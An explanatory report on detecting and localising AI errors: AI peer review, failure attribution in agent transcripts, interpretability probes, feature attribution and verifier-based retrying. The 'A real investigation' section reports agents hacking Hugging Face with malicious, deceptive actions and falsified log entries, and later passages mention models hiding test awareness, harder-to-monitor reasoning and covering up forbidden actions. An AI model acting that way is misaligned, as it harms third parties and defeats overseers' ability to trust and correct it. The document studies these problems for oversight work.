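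A critique model's score also depends on how closely its report must match the known error to count as a hit. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of general-purpose models and two commercial AI reviewing tools. The scoring was strict: an AI judge counted a comment only if it precisely matched a planted error. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93.

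The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures. These errors have no faulty line to point to, as with the missing discount in the shop program.

The lower scores don't contradict the CRED result, because Litvak planted ten errors in each paper instead of one, used slightly older models, and made the errors harder after his first set proved too easy. He didn't measure false alarms, but he counted the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512, or about 51 per paper, and roughly seven of those 51 matched a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors with only 227 comments, so it was again the more sparing critic. Many of the comments that didn't match a planted error may still be right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked those comments.

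Errors that authors made by accident are probably a better test than planted ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on mathematics preprints containing errors that their authors later corrected. Even with eight attempts per paper, the verifiers missed about 40% of these errors. The verifiers also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the corrections. Some of these could be real errors that the authors never noticed, so the true precision is unknown.

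According to the article that Cowen quotes, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on all 1,000 of their generated papers, and it found errors in every one and severe errors in 842. For the same article, the research-checking company Refine examined 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals, using AI models and a human reviewer who looked for serious errors. The models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only about one paper in ten had a grave error. If a verifier finds something wrong with every paper, knowing that a paper was flagged doesn't help an editor choose between them. The editor needs to know what each error is and whether it affects the result, and somebody has to check the verifier's explanations.

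## Finding the failing step in an agent's transcript

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as opening a web page or running a program, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Developers often divide a task among several agents, with one making a plan and others carrying out parts of it. Developers can usually tell that a run has failed from a wrong answer or an unfinished task, but they still have to find out which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this problem failure attribution.

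Finding the failing step in an agent's transcript is a form of localization, but it is often harder than finding the wrong line in a proof. A mistake changes what later agents see and do, and one of those agents may have been responsible for catching it.

### Two definitions of the failing step

Most work on the subject uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that some agent made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

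Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one is the decisive error. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on a run that never took place.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for checking the work, the run can still recover until that agent misses the mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also asks when failure became inevitable.

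Suppose a café emails a request for 40 rolls in all for its two branches, and a team of agents handles the order:

| Step | Agent | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planner | Asks the others to order what the email requests |
| 2 | Reader | Reports that the café wants 40 rolls for each branch |
| 3 | Buyer | Drafts an order for 80 rolls |
| 4 | Checker | Should compare the draft with the email, but approves it without opening the email |
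| 5 | Buyer | Sends the order, which nobody can cancel |
| 6 | Planner | Reports that the task is complete |

Correcting step 2 would have saved the run, because the buyer would have drafted an order for 40 rolls. Correcting step 4 would also have saved it, because the checker would have sent the draft back. The failing step under the counterfactual definition is the earlier of the two, the reader's step 2. The run was still recoverable after that step because the checker had not yet seen the draft, so the failing step under the inevitability definition is the checker's step 4.

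Failure wasn't certain even then, because the buyer might have noticed the mistake before sending the order. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a chance to recover only if some agent was responsible for taking it.

The developers could use both answers. If they improve only the reader, the checker will approve the next bad draft. If they improve only the checker, the team will keep producing drafts that it has to redo.

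In their counterfactual definition, Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive. In the bakery solution, someone could correct the harmless slip in step 2, correct every later step as well, and reach the right answer. In the definition from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the run continues by itself from the corrected step, which rules out those later corrections. But agents don't behave the same way every time, so a corrected run might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In practice, both the annotators and Liao and colleagues' method infer what would have happened from the transcript, without rerunning anything.

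Some methods mix the two definitions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to find the error without which the run could have succeeded, but the prompt also refers to an error that "made recovery unlikely". For the order of rolls, these two descriptions could lead to different steps.

There may also be no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that there always is one, and collects judgments from several experts on each run. *DoVer* (2025) points out that agents often abandon a plan and start again, so one transcript can contain several attempts, possibly each with its own mistake. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

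### How often models find the step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from a hand-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

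In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o did little better on this benchmark than guessing, and sometimes worse. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models in October 2026, again by simply prompting them:

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole transcript at once (2025) | 14% | 4% |
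| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15% | 9% |
| Best of the newer models (October 2026) | 52% | 39% |

In this test, GPT-5.6 Terra scored best on the short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored best on the long runs, which averaged 29. Finding the agent that made the mistake was easier than finding the step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs but the right step in only 36%.

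Zheng and colleagues appear to have used only about half of the benchmark. Every percentage they report for prompting corresponds to a whole number of transcripts out of 63 for the short runs and out of 28 for the long ones. The best scores are therefore probably 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 40% to 64% and 24% to 58%. One transcript changes a score by 1.6 points on the short runs and 3.6 on the long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra leads Opus 5 by a single transcript on the short runs, so the test doesn't show which model is best. Even the drop from 52% on the short runs to 39% on the long ones could be due to chance.

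The long runs in this test may also have been easier than usual. Liao and colleagues' grouped lengths for all 58 imply an average of more than 40 steps, so Zheng and colleagues must have left out some of the longest runs or counted steps differently.

Other evidence shows that the failing step is harder to find in longer runs. The accuracy of all of Zhang and colleagues' (2025) methods fell to nearly zero on runs of more than about 90 steps. A more elaborate method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 53% of all 184 runs, but in only 17% of those with 33 steps or more.

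Deng and colleagues also tried simple prompts on all 184 runs, with three recent models. Giving a model the whole transcript at once identified the failing step in 15% to 18% of runs. Repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake raised this to between 32% and 38%. But the whole-transcript prompt came within three steps of the failing one in 61% to 73% of runs, about as often as their own method. These rates are high partly because most of the runs have ten steps or fewer, so a seven-step window covers much of the run. Still, a developer willing to read the neighbouring steps gains little from their more elaborate method.

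Planted errors were again easier to find than natural ones. On Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose designers inserted errors into runs, simple prompts found the failing step about 70% of the time and Deng and colleagues' method up to 80%. Explaining the error was much harder than locating it. Even with a fixed list of categories, such as a hallucination or a wrong setting for a tool, the method chose the right one in at most 41% of the text runs and 50% of the runs with images or video.

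Attribution can also be useful when many of the individual answers are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues added up GPT-4o's answers over all the long runs, all three of their prompting methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. That might be all a team needs to decide which agent to improve first.

### What fuller records add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If the transcript of the roll order omitted the café's email, nobody could tell whether the reader had misread it in step 2 or the café had asked for 40 rolls per branch. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from the agents' outputs alone.

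The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs with complete records, including each agent's instructions and inputs and the system's design. An AI agent that could search these records and was given the correct final answer found the failing step in 30% of runs. When it had only the outputs from each run, it found the step in 17%. Removing only the inputs reduced the score to 19%, so the missing inputs accounted for most of the loss.

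TraceElephant also lets an investigator restart a run from a suspect step and change something, which directly tests what would have happened otherwise. This raised the score only from 30% to 33%, or six more runs. Restarting can rule out a wrong step, but it can't help if the investigator never suspects the right one. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher on the same records.

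### Drawing a graph of the run

A transcript lists steps in the order they happened, but an error spreads through the later steps that use earlier information. In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table from step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the mistake was in the comparison at step 16. Linking the three steps makes the mistake easy to find, even with other steps in between.

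*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw such links for the whole run. The method, CHIEF, first divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced. It then links steps that pass information to one another. Next, it describes what each subtask should have achieved and works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks that fell short. For each suspect step, it checks whether the error arose there or came from an earlier step, and drops errors that the agents later corrected.

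Given the right final answer, the model found the failing step in 13% of short runs and 5% of long ones without the graph. The graph alone raised these scores to 25% and 19%, and the full method raised them to 52% and 29%. But the graph alone lowered the model's accuracy at naming the agent in long runs from 50% to 38%. The full method used about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per long run, compared with 22,000 for one simple prompt.

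Deng and colleagues tested more directly whether the links matter. Their method shortlists suspect steps, then uses a graph of how errors spread to choose among them. Removing the links but keeping the shortlist reduced accuracy from 53% to 40%. The shortlist contained the right step in 83% of runs, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong step from it.

Liao and colleagues also look for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. Their method, using GPT-4o and not given the correct final answer, found the failing step in 50% of short runs and 33% of long ones. This is close to what Zheng and colleagues got from much newer models with simple prompts. But Liao and colleagues' method contains rules for assigning responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. These rules may make its answers match the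 annotators' conventions more closely.

These graphs are weaker evidence than the causal graph that CALI used for taxi rides and the test rig, because a language model infers them from the transcript. Wang and colleagues warn that a link the model invents can lead to a wrong diagnosis. An older alternative is to rerun the task many times and compare the runs statistically, much as Tarantula compares tests. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, FAMAS, which works this way, found the failing step in 41% of long runs, more than CHIEF did, but in only 24% of short ones. It used about 430,000 tokens per long run.

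All these methods work from the transcript, but Zheng and colleagues report that the activations of small models often contain more information about the failing step than their answers do.

### A real investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an attempt to reconstruct what happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

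They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so reading all the transcripts would take about 65,000 hours even if each were only a million tokens long.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out passages for people to inspect. The work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which METR received free. The team also needed OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

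The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain. It believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

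GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem.

METR also could not rule out that its AI reader had deliberately deceived it, since about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the team doesn't believe the reader deceived them but cannot confirm this. Hall and Thompson have since tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled, and found that catching more misbehaviour meant more false alarms.

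The records were incomplete. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones they found were small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden changes.

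METR still established the main sequence of events and which models took part. It also identified a contributing cause: many of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible. It couldn't explain why many runs ended at the same time on July 12. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain part of their behaviour, but this question was outside the investigation's scope.

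An incident like this may have no decisive error, meaning no single step whose correction would have changed the outcome. About 1,200 agents were working in parallel, so if one had not taken a crucial step, another might have taken it later.

Transcripts alone would not be enough to find out why the models were disposed to act as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to measure how they affect the behaviour.

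## Looking inside the model for the cause

Even a complete transcript may not show why a model went wrong. When the model in the bakery example gives the café 40 rolls for each branch, it may never have processed the words "in all", or it may have processed them and lost that information before step 4. The text would be the same either way, so researchers use interpretability tools to look for the difference in the model's activations.

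A language model processes text in layers, with a few dozen in a small model. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds its results to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, then a block called an MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

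*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) separates measurements of a model, such as reading its activations, from interventions, such as changing them. A measurement can show that some internal quantity tends to accompany errors. To find out whether the quantity causes the errors, an investigator has to change it and see whether they go away.

### Reading an activation and changing it

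A linear probe measures whether a model's activations contain information about a particular property, such as whether a solution misreads the problem. Researchers train it on activations from many examples, perhaps 1,000 solutions, that people have labelled for that property. Training gives each number in the activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for misreadings and low for the rest. If the probe does well on new solutions, the activations contain information about misreadings. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies misreadings, such as the length of the problem.

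Activation patching is an intervention. It needs two prompts that are nearly the same but lead to different outputs. Suppose the model reads "40 rolls in total" correctly but misreads "40 rolls in all". The investigator runs both prompts and saves the activations from the good run. They then rerun the bad prompt, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the good run, and compare the model's scores for writing "40" and "80" as the café's share. With made-up numbers:

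| Run | Score for "40" minus score for "80" | Share of the difference restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "In total" | +3 | |
| "In all" | −2 | |
| "In all", with the last word's activation replaced at layer 5 | +2 | 4/5 = 80% |
| "In all", with the last word's activation replaced at layer 20 | −1.5 | 0.5/5 = 10% |

The wording affects the answer mostly through the layer-5 activation at that word. By layer 20, the model has copied the information elsewhere. The investigator tested this cause by changing that activation, and the answer changed. However, this explains only the difference between these two prompts, and it doesn't show what the activation represents. Patching can also miss a component that matters if another one takes over when the investigator changes it.

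### Whether models know the failing step without saying so

Zheng and colleagues also probed seven small open-weight models to find the failing step in an agent run. They fed each model the transcripts of failed runs and recorded its activations at the last token of every step. They trained probes to distinguish the failing step from the others, using runs where the failing step was already known. On a new run, they picked the step that the probe scored highest.

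Zheng and colleagues also tried an intervention they call grafting. Just before a model answers, some of its attention heads attend most strongly to the failing step, and others contribute most to the step number it writes. The researchers used labelled runs to find up to five heads of the first kind, and the numbers the model wrote to find up to five of the second. On a new run, grafting chooses a step by a vote across the first group, then pushes that step's number into the output of the second group.

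The results for the largest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, were:

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of three prompts | 14% | 7% |
| Grafting | 30% | 11% |
| Probe | 48% | 29% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, in which a model has the information but fails to express it. But their probe learned from labelled failures, and the prompted model they compared it with did not. A probe can learn from labels where in a run the failing step usually is, as well as what an error looks like, and the study has no baseline that uses position alone.

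*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports such baselines for the same benchmark. In the short runs, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, which *ReCast* (2026) confirms, and always naming the second is right 26% of the time. In the long runs, always naming the best fixed step is right 13% of the time. Qwen's prompted answers are therefore worse than a rule that doesn't read the transcript, and the probe's 48% should be compared with 26%, not 14%.

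The probe still scores higher. Its 48% is probably 30 runs out of 63, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 60%. The probes for the other six models scored between 37% and 46% on the same runs, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the true figure may be lower than 48%. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of 56 places in Qwen and don't say how they chose the one they report. With so few test runs, the best of 56 similar probes could easily beat a typical one by several points through luck.

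The evidence from grafting is weaker. Its 30% score is probably 19 correct out of 63 runs, and always naming the second step would get about 16. In two of the other six models, grafting scored below 26%. Zheng and colleagues may also have selected voting heads that always attended to the second step, since such heads would have matched the labels fairly often. Grafting does improve the model's answers, but part of what it transmits may be a good guess about position.

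A probe also learns from its labels which step the annotators count as the failing one. Naagarajan and Streif tested how much this choice matters with customer-service agents, most of which failed by giving up. In those cases, the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up as the failing step, while a language-model judge tended to name an earlier step. Telling the judge about this convention raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

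A fairer test of Zheng and colleagues' conclusion would give the prompted model the same labelled runs as examples, and would compare the probe with a classifier given only the step's number and the length of the run. So far, their results support the claim that the activations contain information about the failing step. They don't establish the stronger claim that the model itself identifies that step, because the probe may be combining pieces of information that the model never combines.

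### Drawing the computation behind one step

An attribution graph attempts to show the whole route from the prompt to an output, whereas a probe gives a score and patching tests one place at a time. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the usual construction. For each MLP, researchers first train a substitute called a transcoder, which imitates the MLP using many features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many of the features respond to something a person can name. The graph for a prompt has a node for each input token, each active feature and each candidate for the next token. The weight of each connection is the amount one node contributes to another.

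Suppose a feature that responds to "the same amount for each" has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a feature for doubling. The connection between them then has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Following the heaviest connections back from "80" might lead through the doubling feature to the words "two branches", which would suggest how the model misread the problem.

The graph describes a version of the model with its MLPs replaced, and that version may compute the answer differently from the original. So the graph is a hypothesis until someone changes one of its features in the original model and gets the predicted effect. Researchers who have applied the method to several models report that it explains only a minority of prompts.

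Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used these graphs at Meta to check reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems and drew a graph for every step it wrote. They then described each graph by its statistics, such as how many features were active, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned to tell right steps from wrong ones using these statistics alone. The scores below are AUROCs, where guessing scores 0.5:

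| Task | Best older method | Graph method | Right steps flagged when the graph method catches 95% of wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
| School word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

The older methods included two simple probes, neither of which scored above 0.56 on any task. Probes may therefore extract information about errors more easily from agent transcripts than from arithmetic, although Zhao and colleagues' probes used the average activation over a step rather than the last one.

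The results are modest on the word problems, which are closest to the bakery example. A checker that caught 95% of the wrong steps would also reject four-fifths of the right ones. The labels for these problems are also less certain, because they came mainly from a larger language model and people checked a substantial share of them, but not all. On the logic task, only about one step in 500 was wrong, so nearly all flags would be false alarms at any threshold that caught most errors.

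The classifier also relies on correlation, since it flags a step when the step's graph resembles those of earlier wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues found that the patterns associated with errors differ greatly between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on arithmetic may not recognise a misreading. But the graph also gives investigators specific features to test. Zhao and colleagues used their analysis to choose individual features, and changing these corrected the model's faulty reasoning. In those cases they had tested the cause of the error, which they could not have done with a probe alone. They consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

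### Tracing a bad reply to a feature

Researchers at OpenAI have looked for the causes of a different kind of failure, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on bad advice in one narrow area starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but breaks down the activations instead of imitating an MLP. They used it to find a feature in GPT-4o that they call a "misaligned persona".

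In the original procedure, the investigators compared the model before and after the bad training, picked out the features whose activity had changed most, and tested how those features affected the model's behaviour. Several features that had become more active caused misaligned replies. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features associated with a helpful assistant that had become less active and were causally linked to good behaviour.

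The weak point is the first step, choosing features by how much they changed in training. After training on bad medical advice, a feature for medical vocabulary might change a lot without contributing to the misbehaviour, while a feature that changed only slightly might be responsible for it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead chooses features by their estimated effect on the reply.

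The estimate multiplies a feature's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and raising it by 0.1 would raise the log-probability of the bad reply by 0.03. The slope is 0.3, so removing the feature should lower the log-probability by about 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A single backward pass through the model gives the slope for every feature. Removing features one at a time would take a separate run for each, or two million runs for the autoencoder in OpenAI's earlier work.

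The calculation assumes that the effect stays proportional all the way from 4 to 0, which it often doesn't. This kind of attribution therefore helps in choosing which features to test, but testing a feature still requires changing it and reading what the model writes.

Some failures may not be traceable to a single feature. Naagarajan and Streif trained 18 sets of sparse features on successful agent runs and looked for features that stood out in failed ones. On the customer-service tasks, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for a distance calculated from all the activations. Their detector could flag runs that were going badly, but no single feature explained why.

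### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

The place where a tool finds that an error arises may not be the best place to fix it. The main evidence for this comes from work on facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its activations for "The Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, did most to bring "Seattle" back. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that the middle MLPs store the fact, and they changed the model's facts by editing the weights there.

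In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing contributed to this success. They edited the same facts at many different layers and found almost no relationship between how well an edit worked and how strongly tracing had pointed to that layer. Some layers were better to edit than others, but they worked about as well for facts that tracing had located elsewhere. They also tried several variations on the editing task, and even in the one most like tracing, the tracing results only slightly improved predictions of how well an edit would work.

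An edit can correct an error at a different point from where it began. In the agents' order for the café, the error began with the reader, but anyone could have corrected the order by changing 80 to 40 in the buyer's draft. A language model also passes information through many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what another contributed. Grafting works this way too, taking information from one set of heads and changing another.

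A successful edit to one part of a model gives little evidence that the part was responsible for the original behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as retraining the whole model.

Other results are more encouraging. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) distinguished the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. Edits to the lookup parts held up better when researchers changed the form of the question or tried to teach the model the old fact again. Hase and colleagues had mainly measured whether an edit took effect. Knowing the location may matter much more for making a change last than for changing one answer. In preliminary work, Anthropic's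 *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer behaviour.

Fixing an output by changing one part of a model is weaker evidence of the error's cause than it appears, because changing many other parts may also fix it. A convincing account of the cause should also predict what happens on other prompts, including those where the error should not occur.

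### Two classifiers with the same answers

The methods described so far start from an output that someone has recognised as wrong. But the cause of a model's outputs can matter even when every available output is right.

Suppose two classifiers read short biographies and decide whether each person is a professor or a nurse. In all the biographies available, the professors are men and the nurses are women. One classifier uses the profession and the other uses the gender, but both are always right on these biographies. A checker who sees only the outputs has no error to detect or locate, even though the second classifier would label a female professor a nurse.

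Samuel Marks and colleagues created this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced, held-out set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%.

They then tried to repair the classifier without using the balanced set. With a sparse autoencoder, they found the 67 features that contributed most to its answers and examined what each one responded to. They judged that 55 were related to gender, such as one that was active on female pronouns. Switching these off raised the accuracy on professions to 89%. Retraining the classifier on the original biographies, with the 55 features still off, raised it to 93%, the same accuracy as a classifier trained on balanced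 data.

This cause has been tested, and finding it did not require any wrong answers. However, a person had to decide that the model should not use gender. A hospital that wanted to classify pronouns would have switched off the other 12 features instead.

The same problem arises in oversight when people can check only the easier questions. One model may answer these by working out what is true, and another by predicting what its evaluators will believe. The two models give the same answers whenever the evaluators are right. Mechanistic anomaly detection might flag when the second model's method starts to produce different answers, but a developer choosing between the models before then needs to know which method each one uses.

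Marks and colleagues identified features by the inputs that activated them. A feature for "she" is easy to recognise this way, but a feature for "true" would be hard to distinguish from one for "experts think this is true", because both would be active on the same checkable sentences. To tell them apart, an investigator would probably have to trace what each feature depends on and what it affects, which is much harder.

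### How far investigators can rely on these tools

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, built from components that people can interpret. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that it expects to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

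Lindsey considers translating activations into ordinary language one promising approach. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative ones.

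During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description of an activation may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them.

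Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The need to look inside models is growing because their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team has also investigated incidents including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

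Investigating why an output is wrong often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led it to act. Activations are the main evidence about the model's thinking. Causes in the context are easier to test, because an investigator can change the prompt and run the model again.

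## Discarding, retrying and repairing an output

Finding the cause of an error takes experiments on the model or its prompt. Someone who only wants a right answer can often skip those experiments, discard the wrong answer and run the model again. Retrying requires only a signal that the answer is wrong.

### How far a bare flag goes

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right in 30% of attempts, and a perfect verifier rejects every wrong answer. If the model makes ten independent attempts, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it produces at least one right answer about 97% of the time.

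The verifier from the first section catches 80% of wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 10% of right ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 27 of the 30 right answers and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 34% of the answers it accepts are wrong. It almost always accepts an answer within ten attempts, but allowing more attempts doesn't lower that percentage, because every accepted answer comes from the same mix. False alarms do much less harm, since each one only leads to another attempt.

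*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The verifier accepts a right answer in a share a = τp of attempts, and accepts any answer in a share s = a + f(1 − p). The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then 1 − a/s. With a false alarm rate of 10%, this gives:

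| Detection rate | Accepted answers that are wrong, if 30% of attempts are right | The same, if 5% of attempts are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 34% | 81% |
| 95% | 11% | 51% |
| 99% | 3% | 17% |

Problems that the model rarely solves need a much better verifier. Limiting the number of attempts also limits the loss from wrong acceptances. If the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability f, wrong acceptances lower the success rate over N attempts by at most N × f. When f is 1%, the loss over three attempts is at most three percentage points.

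Making more attempts can even make the results less valuable. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of a correct answer per attempt on four-fifths of the problems and a 5% chance on the rest, nobody knows which are which, and accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good. With the 80% verifier, an attempt gains 0.27 − 0.14 = 0.13 on average on an easier problem and loses 0.19 − 0.045 = 0.145 on a harder one. After five rejections, the chance that the problem is a harder one has risen from 20% to 48%, and a sixth attempt would lose slightly more than it gains, so it would be better to give up even if computing were free.

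In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in real programs. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored how much computation the attempts used. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the larger set more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried. A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem because it doesn't accept invalid proofs.

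### When starting again becomes expensive

Long tasks leave more room for error. If a task has 50 steps, each step has a 2% chance of going wrong and any error ruins the result, only 36% of runs succeed. Someone who discards every failed run and starts again will need 50/0.364, or about 137 steps on average. With a perfect verifier, the alternatives are:

| What the verifier judges | Response to an error | Steps at a 2% error rate | Steps at a 5% error rate |
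| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finished run | Start again | 137 | 650 |
| The finished run, naming the first wrong step | Resume from that step | 76 | 117 |
| Every step as it happens | Start again | 87 | 240 |
| Every step as it happens | Redo that step | 51 | 53 |

In the second row, an error at step k adds 51 − k steps, because the model has to redo that step and everything after it. At the 2% error rate, this adds up to 26 extra steps over the 50-step task. The table excludes the work of checking, which is greatest when the verifier judges every step.

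The imperfect verifier also works better when it checks each step instead of only the finished run, provided it is as reliable on steps as on whole runs. At the 2% error rate, getting an accepted run then takes about 56 steps, including retries, and 20% of accepted runs contain an error. Checking only finished runs raises these figures to about 110 steps and 28%.

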